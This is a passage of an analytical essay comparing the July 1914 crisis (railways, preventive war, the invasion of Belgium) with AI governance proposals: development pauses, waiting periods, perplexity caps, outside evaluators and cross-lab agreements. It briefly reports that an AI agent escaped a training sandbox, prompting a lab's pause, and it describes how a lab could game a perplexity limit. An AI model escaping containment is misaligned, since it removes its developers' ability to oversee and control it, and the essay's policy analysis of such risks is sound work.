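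Historians have not settled these questions. Introducing the forum he wrote with colleagues, Jervis quotes a 1929 review about four fair-minded historians who used the same materials and could not agree even on the facts. He expects periods of consensus to come and go. In 2007 the historian John Röhl still saw something close to a consensus that German and Austro-Hungarian policies had caused the war. By 2014, after several new books had appeared, R. J. W. Evans thought Fischer's thesis "almost dead", but in 2017 Schuker wrote that some version of it still dominated in the English-speaking world. Claims about what most scholars believe therefore depend on who made them and when.

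### The closing window

Copeland thinks Germany preferred war because it feared decline. Russia had three times Germany's population and was growing quickly, helped by French loans. Its military programme and the strategic railways in its western provinces would not be complete until about 1917. On 6 July Riezler noted that once these railways reached into Poland, Germany's position would be untenable, and that the future belonged to Russia. Bethmann later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", because the generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

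The railways matter in this account because of their future effects. Schuker writes that Russia still needed forty days to meet its mobilization commitments to France, and the German plan allowed about six weeks to defeat France. If new lines had cut the Russian time to, say, thirty days, a large Russian army would have been ready well before the German troops could return from the west. Staff officers could have calculated this in a quiet year. Gavin's "wasting asset" argument has the same logic, although he thinks political rivalries caused the war.

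Russia appears to have built up its western forces for defensive reasons. Between 1909 and 1911 it moved much of its army back towards the Volga, where it could respond to threats from either direction. According to Schuker, it reversed this in 1912 after its attempts to appease Germany had failed. The new deployment and its supporting railways made Russia safer but Germany less safe, a security dilemma that developed over several years.

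Reassurance could do little to ease this fear. In his letter of 18 July, Jagow conceded that the Russian government was peace-loving and even half friendly to Germany. But he wrote that governments change, and that in a few years Russia would be strong enough to overturn the balance of power. Sazonov could not promise that his successors would keep the peace. In the timetable story, by contrast, a believable assurance about the next few days could in principle have calmed everyone.

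Other Germans saw the same trends and drew a different conclusion. Hamilton and Herwig write that a week before the assassination, Wilhelm II asked the banker Max Warburg whether attacking at once would be better than waiting for Russia to finish rearming. Warburg replied that Germany was growing stronger with every year of peace. Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador who received Jagow's letter, answered that the general staff had talked of such a war since Bismarck's time and that Russia had no motive to attack. The shift in power may have made war more tempting, but German leaders still had an alternative.

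Germany could also have tried to keep its lead by spending more. Niall Ferguson, whose historical work Trachtenberg cites, calculated that Germany spent only about 3.5% of its national income on defence on the eve of the war, and argued that its political institutions prevented it from raising more. But according to Hamilton and Herwig, German army spending grew by 104.6% between 1910 and 1913, compared with 20.8% in Russia and 7.6% in France. These figures suggest that Germany's decline was partly a matter of taxes and domestic politics, which makes it harder to treat the decline as imposed by technology. They do not show that German fears were groundless, since most of the Russian programme was still to come.

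Railways can still be a structural cause on this reading, because new lines changed the expected balance of power and gave German leaders a reason to fight early. We don't know how large that reason was, because population, French money and Russian army reforms were shifting the balance the same way. But this account undercuts the 2019 premise that the war came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. A preventive war may have a defensive motive, but somebody still has to decide to start it. The uncertainty was also about what Russia would want years later, while the railway passage is about what armies were doing that week.

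### Whether a chosen war is misuse

If Germany went to war to dominate Europe, as Lieber argues, its military use of the railways was plainly unethical, which is enough to count as misuse under the 2019 definition. The case for misuse is much less clear if Bethmann went to war because he feared Russia, or only took a risk that he hoped would turn out well.

Trachtenberg's comparisons with later crises show how hard it is to assign blame for a war. By one account, President Kennedy accepted a one-in-three chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and most people regard him as a hero. In 1941 President Roosevelt wanted to bring the United States into the war before Germany could consolidate its conquests in Russia, and few condemn him for that. Trachtenberg concludes that willingness to risk war, or to fight while the odds are good, cannot by itself make a government guilty. He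 doubts that historical evidence alone can settle such questions. Schuker sees no substantive difference between explaining who caused the First World War and judging who was to blame for it.

Jervis suggests that people may judge a war partly by its result. He thinks few agonize over responsibility for the war of 1870 partly because Prussia won it quickly. Judging this way would be a serious problem for misuse as a category of risk, because an analyst has to decide whether something is misuse before knowing how it will end. Kennedy's decision, for example, cannot have become ethical only because the Soviet Union backed down.

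The clearest case of misuse in 1914 was the German invasion of Belgium. As Hamilton and Herwig note, Prussia had signed the 1839 treaty guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality, and for a decade before the war German strategy had involved breaking it. The invasion was wrong by a standard that Germany's own predecessor state had accepted, whether the men who ordered it were greedy or afraid. It was also a central purpose of the German timetables.

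This does not rule out structural causes. Fear of Russian railways may have made the misuse more likely, much as competition made engineers at Uber more willing to switch off a brake. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe chose the railways to show that a technology can do great harm even when nobody deliberately misuses it, and a planned attack on a neutral country is a poor illustration of that. Limiting the example to Russia and France, whose leaders have a better claim to have acted defensively, would not solve the problem, since Russia's mobilization was so dangerous mainly because of Germany's planned response.

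## What each reading recommends for AI policy

A government that wants to avoid another July 1914 has to decide what went wrong. If fear of being late trapped cautious leaders, the government should look for agreements that make waiting safer for everyone. If general staffs failed their governments, it should find out what its own armed forces have planned. If some leaders wanted war, it should deter aggression and try to settle the underlying dispute. AI policymakers face the same choice, and a remedy for one of these problems can make another worse.

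### Remedies for fear, poor planning and aggression

Zwetsloot and Dafoe favour collective norms and institutions. These require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor compliance, and political means to punish violations. They warn that success is not guaranteed even with all of these in place. Their two precedents are the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer. The missile treaty is closer to the railway example because it helped each side trust its ability to retaliate, which made waiting less dangerous. The Montreal Protocol dealt with pollution, a harm more like that of the combustion engine.

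They also wanted governments to start while relations were calm, to avoid arguing about procedure and solutions at the same time. In July 1914, governments had to arrange mediation and work out terms in the same few days, and they did neither.

The organizational reading calls for outside review. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes that every leading AI company admit embedded evaluators. These outsiders would have roughly an employee's access and would check whether the company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described. The equivalent in 1914 would have been a civilian who read the German deployment plan and told Bethmann how soon the army had to reach Liège.

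But Germany's civilian leaders had known for years that the army would go through Belgium, and they let the plan stand. Reviewers therefore need someone with the power and the will to act on what they find. Amodei would let the government block AI training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports this on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He expects some of the government's decisions to be disputed, however, because the science of risk assessment is still immature.

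Leaders also need more options. annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a developer should test each new version of a model for a fixed period before using it internally for anything else. In an emergency, an auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a standards body would then confirm or revoke the decision. Wilhelm II needed an exception of this kind on 1 August 1914, but his staff had not prepared one.

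On the deliberate reading, people who cause harm should expect to be penalized for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough because incentives are misaligned. One reason may be that a company can lose no more than it owns, however large the catastrophe. No court can reliably hold a great power liable for a war, so states must rely mostly on deterrence to discourage one another from causing harm.

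Deterrence does not resolve the dispute between the United States and China. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and Chinese officials presumably fear an American lead. An agreement on the speed of development would not settle how either country might use the technology afterwards.

### AI that shortens warning time

If two nuclear powers use AI to track each other's missiles and to speed up conventional attacks, a leader who receives an alarm has to respond before anyone can check it.

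An invented example shows how losing the time to check alarms could change a leader's decisions. In a severe crisis, 40 of every 100 alarms are real. A second check takes ten minutes, confirms all 40 real attacks and rules out 57 of the 60 false alarms. With time for the check, a leader who acts only on confirmed alarms acts on 43, of which 3 are false. Without it, every alarm has a 40% chance of being real. In the mobilization game, a leader who would lose a great deal by being late acted at any probability above one third, while a leader with less to lose acted only above 60%. At 40%, the first leader would act on all 100 alarms, including the 60 false ones, while the second would act on none and rely on retaliating after a real attack.

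The structural remedy is to raise the threshold. The two states could agree not to track each other's submarines or automate launches, though such promises would be hard to verify. Each could also build forces that can survive an attack, as Schelling recommended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say coordinated action is often the most effective response to structural risk, but a state can take this step alone and improve its own incentives. A hotline would help in another way, by letting leaders quickly ask about an alarm. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set one up with China for AI incidents.

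An organizational analyst would ask whether the ten minutes had really disappeared. Perhaps the armed forces bought a system that recommends an immediate launch because nobody asked for a smaller step, such as dispersing mobile missiles. Outside reviewers could run drills with the actual political leaders, feed false alarms into the system and list which steps are irreversible. They could also check the military's estimate of the harm a delay would cause. If the generals have exaggerated that harm, correcting the estimate raises the threshold without a treaty.

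A leader who wants war does not need an alarm to start one, but could use a false alarm as a pretext. More warning time helps the intended victim but does not change the attacker's aims. The remedies are a credible threat of retaliation, records that would later show who knew an alarm was false, and talks about the underlying dispute.

| Reading | Main remedy in this case | What could happen if the reading is wrong |
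|---|---|---|
| Structural | Limits on tracking and automated launch; forces that survive an attack | An aggressor uses the agreement to gain time |
| Organizational | Independent drills; a step between waiting and launching | Leaders with better plans take more risks |
| Deliberate | Threats, accountability and talks about the dispute | Threats alarm a rival that only wanted security |

Forces that can survive an attack are useful on two of these readings, because they let a frightened government wait and give an aggressive one less to gain from attacking. A government that is unsure of its rival's motives should probably start with such forces.

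### One developer's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining its next model looks like a test of the one-agent counterfactual. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, was put off from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

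Lifland reported that the AI Futures Project's model estimates that one company holding back for six weeks delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is probably small for reasons unrelated to the one-agent question, so it doesn't clearly show that the answer is "no".

Lifland notes that Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff could keep looking for better training methods during the delay for the postponed run to use. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call such unused progress an overhang. They also think that post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a capable assistant or agent, might be enough to make existing models into superhuman AI researchers. They were discussing a cap on pretraining, but the same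 reasoning applies to a delay. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic may have just finished one round of pretraining and been about to turn to post-training anyway.

Estimates for a different policy support this explanation. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated how such a waiting period would affect when superintelligence (ASI) arrives. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not independent of Lifland's.

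| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
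| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, a two-week wait seems to achieve far more than a six-week delay in pretraining. The wait applies to every new model, and it slows research because the company has to work with an older one. Gould and Bostock explain that even this effect is limited, because the older model is only slightly behind.

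None of these explanations involves a rival. Even if Anthropic were the only AI developer in the world, delaying one pretraining run while research continued might gain only a few days. A proper test would compare a six-week pause in all AI development at Anthropic with the same pause at every leading lab. If the first pause gained days and the second gained weeks, competition would be the likely reason.

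The one-agent question is about risk, but the estimate also covers only dates. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the delay could reduce the risk even if it doesn't change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

There is better evidence of structural risk outside the 1914 example. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that the company says the pause had "a real competitive cost". A report summarized by Fudan University argues that a lab that stops alone falls behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

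RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, makes a similar argument with illustrative numbers. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The argument's weakness is that every lab can use it. If each company's leaders believe theirs is the safest, they all have a reason to continue, and most of them must be wrong. Faith in attack had a similar effect before 1914.

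### Limits that labs would agree on

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay made news, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to the structural remedy. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin, they argue that shared rules would keep cautious labs from being left behind.

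The proposal meets some of the conditions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe set in 2019. It offers a common measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next tokens (words or parts of words) the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Giving even one correct token a probability of zero makes the perplexity infinite. Larsen and colleagues point out that a lab could exploit this by building a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but still be extremely capable. That trick would be obvious, but auditors would have to read the lab's training algorithms and data to catch subtler ones.

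Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they do not say where it should be. They also do not say who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules.

How much the missing penalty matters depends on what the labs want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each lab would gain by racing ahead even if all the others stopped. If that description is right, a limit without a penalty will fail. But if each lab would rather stop as long as the others do, proof that the others have stopped may be enough.

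Anthropic has also suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said that the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the call is genuine and thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. A company's decision to keep racing cannot show whether such a call is genuine, because a company that would gladly stop if its rivals did may still race while they continue. Its willingness to accept inspection and binding limits would be better evidence.

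Agreed limits could also recreate part of the 1914 problem. If labs keep finding better algorithms without using them, a lab that breaks the agreement could advance very quickly, so the others would worry about being second. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict algorithmic progress too. They still support a perplexity limit on its own, because it would slow development and labs could improve the rules later.

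An agreement among American labs would leave out China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, and so would probably require an international deal. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants to coordinate with China while continuing export controls. He thinks good choices by developers can make the risk very small. Much of their disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is, which cannot be settled by studying 1914.

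### Where AI development differs from rail mobilization

Most AI developers are firms, so Congress could impose a waiting period on every American lab. No authority could order both Russia and Germany to wait in 1914, so in this respect the labs are more like Uber and its competitors than like the great powers.

Firms can also influence each other by attracting staff. Amodei asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The general staffs of 1914 did not compete for each other's officers, but this difference may shrink, since OpenAI writes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

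A lab's unused algorithms are much harder to see than a railway line. In this respect AI is more like the cyber capabilities that Gavin compared with railways than the railways themselves. A lab may therefore race to catch up with a competitor that is not ahead.

AI development also has no equivalent of a general mobilization order. A lab can postpone pretraining while it continues post-training and research, so its leaders have the kind of partial options the tsar lacked. Those options may achieve little, as the estimate for Anthropic's delay suggests, and may not reassure rivals who cannot see what else the lab is doing.

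Labs also measure their leads in months, which leaves more time to negotiate than governments had in July 1914. That could change if AI systems begin to build their own successors. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has compared such an "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. If a lead of a few weeks could become decisive, labs would face pressure much more like that on the general staffs.

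Some scholars would object to the language of pressure. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites the historian Alex Roland, who argues in *War and Technology* (2016) that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People choose first when they create the technology and again when they adopt it. Dafoe used the same image in his 2025 interview but said that competition forces us through.

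Roland's view usefully corrects Taylor's timetable thesis, since governments chose to build strategic railways and chose again to use them for war. But it does not refute the structural reading. One lab's restraint may change little if its rivals go ahead, though labs and governments could still decide together to wait.

Roland adds that people who want to use a technology may pay others to develop it. France did something like this when it lent Russia money for strategic railways, and investors and governments do it when they fund AI research. If Roland is right, these investors and governments share responsibility for the choice to pursue AI with the labs that train the models.
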